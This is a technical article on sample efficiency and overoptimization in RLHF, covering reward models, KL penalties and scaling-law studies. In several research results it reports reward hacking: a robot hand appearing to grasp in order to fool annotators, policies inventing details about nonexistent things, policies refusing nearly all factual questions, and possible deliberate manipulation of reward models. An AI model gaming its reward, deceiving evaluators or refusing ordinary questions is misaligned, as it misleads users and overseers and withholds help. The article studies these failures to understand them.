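# Sample efficiency and policy overfitting in reinforcement learning from human feedback

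## How RLHF uses feedback, and where the trade-off arises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a rule that scores it, such as the tone of a helpful answer or the quality of a summary. Researchers developed the modern form in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to language models. It became widely known through ChatGPT. As of 2026, it is one of several training stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant.

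RLHF trains a language model on human judgements indirectly. Developers first fit a scoring model to a limited number of judgements, and then train the language model to score well. Training the language model too little leaves some of the information in the judgements unused. But the scoring model is only an approximation, so training too long produces outputs that score well because of errors in the scoring model.

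### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method that most later work follows, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. RLHF starts from the resulting supervised model. The *policy* is the language model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the supervised model usually serves as the *reference policy*, which developers use to measure how far the policy has drifted.

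The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking can be split into pairs, and the basic unit of feedback is the *label*, a judgement of which of two responses is better. Much of the method's appeal is that judging responses is easier than writing them, but labels are noisy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators, or between annotators and researchers, in three language-model projects.

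From the labels the developers fit a *reward model*, typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number per response. The usual fitting method assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preference, under which the chance that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores *r*:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

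Here *x* is the prompt and *y* a response. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice, with *c* for the chosen response and *r* for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1 and response B at 0. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is σ(1), or 0.73. If the judge chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the judge chooses B, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction to the scores is larger. If further training on the label "A is better" widens the gap to 3, the predicted probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. The loss never reaches zero, so if no other label contradicts this one, further training on it keeps widening the gap. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the loss,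 because the labels give information only about differences between scores.

Policy training comes last and, in its basic form, involves no human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabelled prompts at this stage. The policy generates a response to a prompt (a *rollout*), the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for human judgement. Most implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

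Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) focuses mainly on two algorithms for this step. One, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second learned model to estimate the expected reward at each point in a response. It makes a token more likely if the result beat that estimate and less likely if it fell short. Once a token's probability, relative to its value when the rollouts were generated, has moved past a set ratio in the intended direction, that token contributes no further change until the next batch of rollouts.

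DeepSeekMath introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's limit but drops the second learned model. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and rates each by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average.

The recipe spread because the contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

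### How far the policy has moved

Training steps are a poor measure of how much a policy has changed, because a step can be large or small. Researchers instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A prompt might have only two possible responses, one plain and one flattering. If the reference policy gives each half the time and the trained policy gives the flattering one 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the reference policy instead gives the flattering response only 1% of the time, the divergence of the same trained policy is 3.8 nats, about ten times as much. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and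 it grows steeply when training makes a rare response common.

Practitioners call this quantity "KL distance", although it is not strictly a distance because it depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them in the first example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the KL distance from rollouts by averaging the difference between the log-probabilities the two policies assign to each sampled response.

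### Labels, rollouts and gradient steps

"Sample efficiency" in RLHF can refer to the use of labels, rollouts, or gradient steps. Rollouts require computation but no human attention, and gradient steps are the individual adjustments to the policy's parameters. Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch of rollouts as common practice, and a developer short of computing power may care a lot about getting more out of each batch.

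Labels are the main concern here because they are the only source of new information about human preferences in the basic pipeline. Researchers can generate more rollouts to learn what the reward model scores highly, but they need labels to learn whether people would agree.

Labels are also expensive and slow to collect. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. At one to ten dollars each, 50,000 labels cost between $50,000 and $500,000. He says a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. A team therefore cannot easily get more labels during a training run, and labels on an old model's responses become less useful as the model changes.

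A judgement from another AI model costs less than a cent by Lambert's estimate, and many teams now use such judgements for some or all of their labels. This greatly eases the budget constraint but does not remove the problem, because AI labels have their own errors. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and AI preference data as less noisy but more biased. A reward model fitted to many consistently biased labels will reproduce the bias. Sample efficiency below thus mainly means *label efficiency*, the improvement in the policy per label collected, whether the labels come from people or from a model that simulates them.

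### Overoptimization and the failures it resembles

Policy overfitting in RLHF is usually a matter of *overoptimization*, which means training past the point where the *gold reward* starts to fall while the proxy reward still rises. The gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as the truth, either human judgement or a larger reward model standing in for it. It typically improves for a while before it declines. In extreme cases, the model produces nonsense that the reward model scores highly, which Casper and colleagues note often happens when language models are trained without a KL penalty. Milder cases include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones.

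Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, judged by the same measure. An overoptimized policy may earn a high proxy reward on both training and new prompts, but the proxy reward doesn't accurately measure the intended goal. In practice, people confuse several other failures with overoptimization.

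**The reward model can overfit its labels before policy training begins.** *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) cites earlier findings that a reward model's loss on unseen comparisons can get worse after a single pass through the data. Training usually stops after one pass. The paper illustrates the cause with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first response with the second a thousand times, and with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that single label has a 27% chance of favouring the third response. If it does, nothing in the data contradicts it, and a reward model fitted to convergence scores the third response infinitely higher than the first. A policy trained on those scores learns to choose the third response, even though its true reward is 0.

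In this example, overfitting causes overoptimization, and Zhu and colleagues attribute both to the standard loss, which handles rare comparisons poorly. This explanation is convincing for their simplified setting but probably too narrow in general. Casper and colleagues observe that many different reward functions can fit the same labels, even with unlimited correct labels. A reward model can therefore pass every test on held-out comparisons and still incorrectly score responses unlike any in the data.

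**The policy can memorise its training prompts.** For example, a team might train a policy for many passes over the same 500 prompts, one of which asks for a packing list for a week in Norway in January. The policy might learn to produce an excellent list, then give the same list to a user who is going to Morocco in July. The reward model is correct about the answer to the training prompt, since human judges would approve of it too. The failure appears on new prompts, where even the proxy reward should be lower. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against results inflated by memorisation by testing on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training.

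It is unclear how common the problem is in RLHF. Lambert describes a 2025 experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained models on a street-navigation task, then changed the form of the directions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. This suggests that reinforcement learning is less prone to memorisation than supervised fine-tuning, but the result comes from a single task that did not involve training on human preferences.

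**Labels can fail to reflect what people want.** Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using feedback from annotators who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be reaching the target. The reward model may have accurately captured the annotators' judgements, but those judgements were wrong. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced the error, and a final evaluation by the same people using the same images would have missed it. Changing when training stops does not solve this problem, because methods for controlling overoptimization can at best bring a policy close to the preferences recorded in the labels.

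### The trade-off

How much a team trains the policy before collecting new labels affects both overoptimization and label efficiency. In principle, a team could collect labels, refit the reward model and train the policy all at once. With language models, teams usually do these in turn, so the reward model stays fixed while the policy moves away from the responses people judged. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT this way. They could repeat the cycle, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies already trained with PPO.

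Casper and colleagues describe the difficulty as balancing efficiency against "overfitting by the policy". The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels after a certain amount of policy training (the *refresh interval*). They write that too short an interval wastes the information in the labels, while with too long an interval "the policy navigates to unreliable regions of the reward model". They class the problem as tractable, meaning that better technique within RLHF could deal with it.

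Training too little on each batch of labels wastes feedback. If a team pays for labels that distinguish good responses from mediocre ones, but stops training before the policy has shifted much towards the good ones, the next batch of labels will be for similar responses and will partly repeat the same information.

The damage at the high end comes from selection. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the flattering response 1% of the time. Suppose people would value the plain response at 1 and the flattering one at 0, but the reward model scores them 1 and 5. Under the reference policy, the average proxy reward is 1.04 and the average true value is 0.99, so the two are close. Policy training makes high-scoring responses more common. By the time the flattering response makes up 90% of outputs, the average proxy reward has risen to 4.6 and the average true value has fallen to 0.1.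 The reward model hasn't changed, but its rare error has become common because training favours the responses it overrates.

The ordinary training record doesn't show whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error in the reward model, because the proxy reward rises in both cases. Testing the reward model on labelled comparisons held back from training helps little if the responses came from the reference policy. In the example, only about one such pair in fifty would contain the flattering response, and the reward model could predict nearly all the others correctly. To find out whether people like the policy's current responses, someone has to pay for new labels on them.

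Casper and colleagues suggest two signals that need no new labels: the KL distance from the reference policy, and disagreement among several reward models fitted to the same task. Both are indirect. A policy must move somewhat away from the reference to improve, so a large KL distance does not show that it has got worse. Disagreement among reward models is a sign that at least some of them are wrong, but models fitted to the same labels can agree because they share a mistake.

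## How true quality rises and then falls against a fixed reward model

Tracing the full rise and fall of the gold reward requires judgements at many points during training. Collecting these from humans is expensive because neighbouring points differ only slightly, so each one needs many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Several studies from 2026 use the same design on newer models.

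### The experiment

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reused the InstructGPT prompts and training method. Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues had fitted to human labels. It scored pairs of responses from the policy to produce 100,000 synthetic labels. They held back 10% for testing and used the rest to fit proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold rewards throughout.

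*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. A small proxy cannot fully capture a large gold model, just as a network of limited size cannot fully capture the complexity of human preferences.

Unlike human labels, the synthetic labels contain no noise, because the response with the higher gold score is always labeled as preferred. The team shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means that responses score, on average, one standard deviation higher than the starting policy's.

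In the main experiment, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and the team fitted each proxy to 90,000 labels. They optimised the policy with PPO, without a KL penalty, and separately with best-of-n sampling.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy generates *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy's parameters don't change, but raising *n* optimizes the responses more strongly for the reward model's score, much as longer training does.

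Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From *n* = 10 answers, a small proxy selected "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From *n* = 100, it selected a rambling answer about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The larger pool contained an answer that the proxy badly overrated. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

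Selection makes some responses more common than they were under the reference policy, so it has a KL distance too. Suppose we rank all possible responses by proxy reward and let *u* be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of *n* samples has the density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1 when *n* is large. The KL distance is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

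$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.4 nats for *n* = 10, 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10 for *n* = 60,000. Because the distance grows with the logarithm of *n*, the resulting policy stays fairly close to the reference policy even when *n* is huge.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a policy has two possible responses, each with probability one half, the true distance cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that *n* samples are unlikely to contain a repeat, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for one-word ones.

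### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the average gold reward *R*. Both use *d*, the square root of the KL distance:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The team fitted the coefficients *a* and *b* (α and β in the original paper) separately for each method. Roughly, *a* sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and *b* sets how fast overoptimization reduces that gain.

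The peak is where the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, so the peak *d\** and its height are:

$$\log d^* = \frac{a}{b} - 1, \qquad R(d^*) = d^*\big(a - (a - b)\big) = b\,d^*$$

For best-of-n, the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, which gives:

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

One caption in the paper gives *a*/2*b* as the maximum best-of-n score, but by the paper's formula this is where the peak occurs, not its height.

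For reinforcement learning with the illustrative values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, log *d\** = 1, so the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when *d* = 2.72, or 7.4 nats. It returns to zero when log *d* = *a*/*b* = 2, at *d* = 7.39, or 54.6 nats.

| KL distance (nats) | *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 |
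| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

The top of the curve is fairly flat. Between 4 and 16 nats, the policy keeps at least 90% of the best possible gain. Beyond 16 nats the gain shrinks quickly, and past 54.6 nats the policy is worse than before training.

Under best-of-n sampling, the gold reward is *d*(*a* − *bd*), a parabola in *d*, the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, it peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. For any positive *a* and *b*, the gold reward returns to zero at four times the peak's KL distance under best-of-n, and at *e*² (about 7.4) times under reinforcement learning.

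The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment up to *n* = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Its slope is infinite at *d* = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training. The team kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

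Comparing the two curves at the same KL distance does not show which method is safer, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, as Lambert also notes. Each training step changes the policy that the previous step produced, and some of those changes add distance without affecting either reward. Best-of-n would need more than 10²⁴ samples per prompt to reach the 54.6 nats of the example. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher gold peak.

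### What more labels and larger models change

Larger proxy reward models made the gold reward peak later and higher. For reinforcement learning, the fits could use the same *a* for every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in *b* shift the peak a lot because *b* determines the logarithm of *d\**. In the worked example, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

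More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 labels. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Larger proxies improved faster above this threshold but needed almost as many labels to reach it. Gao and colleagues say that some of their other internal results contradicted this last finding, so it may be specific to their set-up.

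The team also tested whether small datasets hurt the reward model only by giving it too few training steps. They compared one pass over 2,000 labels, four passes over the same labels, and one pass over 8,000 different labels. The loss on held-out labels was 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655 respectively, where random guessing gives 0.693. Gold reward did not improve with the extra passes but rose substantially with the extra labels. This is direct evidence that computation cannot replace labels when fitting a reward model, though the team chose dataset sizes on either side of the threshold, where new labels help most.

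Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how *a* and *b* depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed a formula for the height of the peak. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 labels. With *M* labels, the peak gold reward grew as a constant plus a multiple of √(log *M*). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a formula using √*M* instead and 57.1% for one using *M*.

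Their theoretical argument treats gold rewards as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy's expected gain then has two limits:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the permitted KL distance and *p* is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* responses, and the labels carry no information about the rest. The highest of *m* draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean, so the gain grows very slowly with the number of labeled responses. If *K* is smaller than the logarithm, the policy has not moved far enough to use all the labels. If *K* is larger, the extra distance cannot improve the guaranteed limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the reward model.

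Each additional label therefore helps much less as the dataset grows. Going from 600 to 6,000 labels raises √(log *M*) by 0.42, while going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by 0.34 and requires 50 times as many additional labels.

The exact formula is less certain than the general pattern. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost as well as its square root, and the square root was clearly better only for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues added labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. A team that spread 600 labels over 600 prompts might get a different curve. The experiments used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of KL-penalised training, so they did not test a trained policy. But a smooth formula fits the results from 600 labels upwards, which suggests that the threshold of 2,000 was specific to the older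 models and is not a general minimum.

Policy size made less difference than Gao and colleagues expected. They trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy's errors sooner in this comparison, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

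### Why the curve turns

Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use an existing classification of the ways this can happen, and two of its categories explain most of the curve.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the effect of random error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. Responses with a high proxy reward tend to have a high gold reward, but they also tend to have had lucky noise. The expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward *x̂* is:

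$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts *X* from *X* + *Z*. If *X* and *Z* have zero mean and equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a response with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, and one with a proxy reward of 6 has an expected gold reward of 3. If the noise has three times the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is one quarter.

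This explains why the proxy reward exaggerates progress, but not why the gold reward falls. The fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward.

The result can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that they are occasionally enormous. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such errors, some policies can earn unlimited proxy reward while being no more useful than the reference policy, even if they stay close to it in KL distance. But the errors looked light-tailed in the existing reward models that the paper measured, so heavy-tailed errors are probably not the main reason for the falls in quality that researchers have observed.

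*Extremal Goodhart* is a better explanation. It occurs when optimisation moves the policy into regions where proxy and gold reward are related differently than in the reward model's training data. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to about 300 words, and the reference policy writes answers of 100 to 250 words. The longer answer wins nearly every comparison, so the reward model learns that length is good, which is correct for every response in its data. Optimisation then pushes the policy to 400 and then 800 words, where the proxy reward is still rising but people like each addition less. The error is systematic and lies in the direction of training, so averaging over more responses doesn't cancel it out.

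Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and therefore most of *b*, to extremal Goodhart. This fits their finding that *b* shrinks as reward models get larger and presumably generalise better. They attribute the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold rewards to regressional Goodhart. But they inferred this division from the shape of the curves and did not measure the two effects separately.

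An inaccurate proxy doesn't always cause true quality to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring response can never reduce true quality. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more common.

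Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed which curves are possible for best-of-n and similar methods. They compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They state a theorem that the gold reward turns at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe the rise and fall as inevitable, but the theorem also allows steady improvement. The limit of one turn also seems too broad a claim, because the theorem covers any bounded gold reward. If gold reward alternated between high and low as the proxy reward increased, the average gold reward could turn several times.

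### Limits of the 2022 measurements

The largest limitation is that the experiment uses a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgment. It measures the gap between a small reward model and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and people. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 samples was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the 0.48 for "A sponge", a ranking most people would disagree with. The proxies and the gold model were also all built from GPT-3 models, so they may share errors that would make the proxies look more reliable than they are.

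The noise-free labels probably also make the results look better than they would with human labels. Some human labels would contradict each other, so a team might need more than 2,000 to pass the threshold. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of noise by drawing labels at random from the gold model's preference probabilities, which reversed a third of them. The peak still followed roughly the same formula, but the fit was looser.

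Gao and colleagues ran almost all their experiments on the InstructGPT prompts with mostly default PPO settings, though they saw similar curves on a question-answering task. They also caution against extrapolating to more capable systems, which might deliberately manipulate the reward model (*adversarial Goodhart*). They thought their own models were too weak to do this. The specific values of *a* and *b* are therefore of little use to a team training a model in 2026, though the general shape of the curves is more likely to carry over.

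### Whether the shape holds on newer models

Three studies published between August and October 2026 tracked gold reward during policy training on recent models. In all three, gold reward rose at first, then fell in some runs and levelled off in others.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a clear fall in gold reward with a different kind of proxy, a rubric, or list of written criteria for a good response. The policy's reward depends on how many criteria its response meets. In a medical experiment, the researchers measured gold reward on harder questions than those used in training. Both rewards rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score then climbed to 72% while the gold score declined, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The policy was worse after 600 steps than at step 240. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points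 from its peak. Written criteria therefore don't prevent overoptimization, at least on questions unlike those in training.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that true quality fell further, on average, when the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They trained Qwen3 policies to write stories, using language models as judges to compare two stories and name the better one. A 32-billion-parameter judge fitted to Reddit votes provided the gold ratings. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Across eight matched pairs of runs, policies lost an average of 130 rating points from peak to finish with reasoning judges, and 60 with judges that gave only a verdict.

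The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out story pairs. In a separate test, training with a judge that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. The newer results suggest that this doesn't hold across judges trained in different ways. However, the gold judge was itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model and may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. In a small check with a different judge, policies from verdict-only training won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

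Policy size also mattered more than in the 2022 experiment. With a reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Raychev and colleagues measured training in steps, not KL distance, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding that policy size doesn't affect the peak. A larger policy might have moved further in each step, although in the 2022 experiment the larger policy moved less per step. Until someone measures the newer policies by KL distance, the earlier finding is doubtful.

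In the third study, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the gold reward mostly levelled off. The researchers trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, using the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. In one run, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. Across the main experiments, it ended at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty, which the main 2022 runs lacked. The gold reward declined more in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty than in runs with stronger ones, which supports this explanation.

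By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the increase in proxy reward had no matching increase in gold reward. In a best-of-64 test, this share fell from 42% for proxies fitted to 5,000 labels to 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

Policies can also get much worse on particular kinds of prompts while the gold curve stays flat. Wang and colleagues asked the trained policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, because that reward model scored confident, specific answers highly. Those trained against the Llama reward model learned to avoid answering. One group left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered and got 2% right, down from 35% right before reinforcement learning. Few prompts in the main evaluation tested for either behaviour, so the average gold reward barely changed.

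## The KL penalty

The KL penalty is the usual restraint on overoptimization in RLHF, and Wang and colleagues credit it for the plateau in their gold curves. The reward model's scores are most trustworthy near the reference policy, and the penalty keeps the policy in that region unless moving away brings enough extra reward to offset it.

### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt *x*, penalised training maximises

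$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0 only the proxy reward matters, and as β grows the best policy approaches the reference policy.

To find the best policy, write both terms as one sum over responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

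The last denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its total, *Z*, gives a distribution π\*, and the objective becomes

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

β log *Z* does not depend on the policy. The remaining divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over several steps.

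The optimal policy therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the response's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. Compared with the reference policy, this multiplies the odds of response 1 over response 2 by exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β).

Real training may stop well short of this optimum. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) compared fine-tuned GPT-2 models with the formula on a task with a known reward. After 2 million sampled continuations, the policies earned much less reward than the optimum at the same KL distance, but longer training closed most of the gap.

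### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: an adequate answer, a good answer, and a rare bad answer that the reward model greatly overrates.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.299 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.001 | 5 | −2 |

The reference policy's average gold reward is 0.299 − 0.002 = 0.297. At β = 2, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e^0.5 and e^2.5, which gives 0.700, 0.493 and 0.012. Dividing each by their sum, 1.205, gives the first row below.

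| β | Adequate | Good | Bad | KL distance (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.581 | 0.409 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.489 | 0.089 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.883 | 5.79 | 4.51 | −1.68 |

At β = 2, the bad answer is ten times as common as before but still makes up only 1% of outputs, and the policy gains more from the good answer than it loses from the bad one. The gold reward peaks at about 0.40 near β = 1.5. At β = 1, most of the gain is gone, and at β = 0.5, the policy is far worse than the starting policy.

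The change is abrupt because β is in an exponent. The reference policy gives the good answer 299 times as often as the bad one, and the reward model scores the bad one 4 points higher. The penalty keeps the bad answer less likely than the good one as long as e^(4/β) is less than 299, which means β above about 0.70. The penalty therefore protects against reward model errors on responses that the reference policy rarely produces, but only up to a certain size.

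The right β therefore depends on how wrong the reward model is. If the model scored the bad answer correctly at −2, β = 0.5 would give a gold reward of 0.76, while β = 2 would give only 0.41 and waste much of the information in the labels. If the model scored the bad answer at 2, it would still wrongly rank that answer first, but β = 0.5 would give a gold reward of 0.71. The proxy reward rises steadily as β falls in the table, so a developer cannot use it to find the right β.

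### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(*r*/β) is the evidence for each response, and π\* is the posterior. Training approximates this posterior by reducing the policy's divergence from π\*, which is called variational inference.

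The penalty coefficient β sets how much weight the evidence gets in the update. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a very weak penalty amounts to taking the evidence as absolute truth, while a strong penalty produces a modest update.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty would matter even with a perfect reward model. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among responses tied for the highest score. A model trained this way to write poems would return the same poem every time. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation and dialogue systems trained for reward alone. With the penalty, the optimal policy keeps some probability on every response the reference policy could produce.

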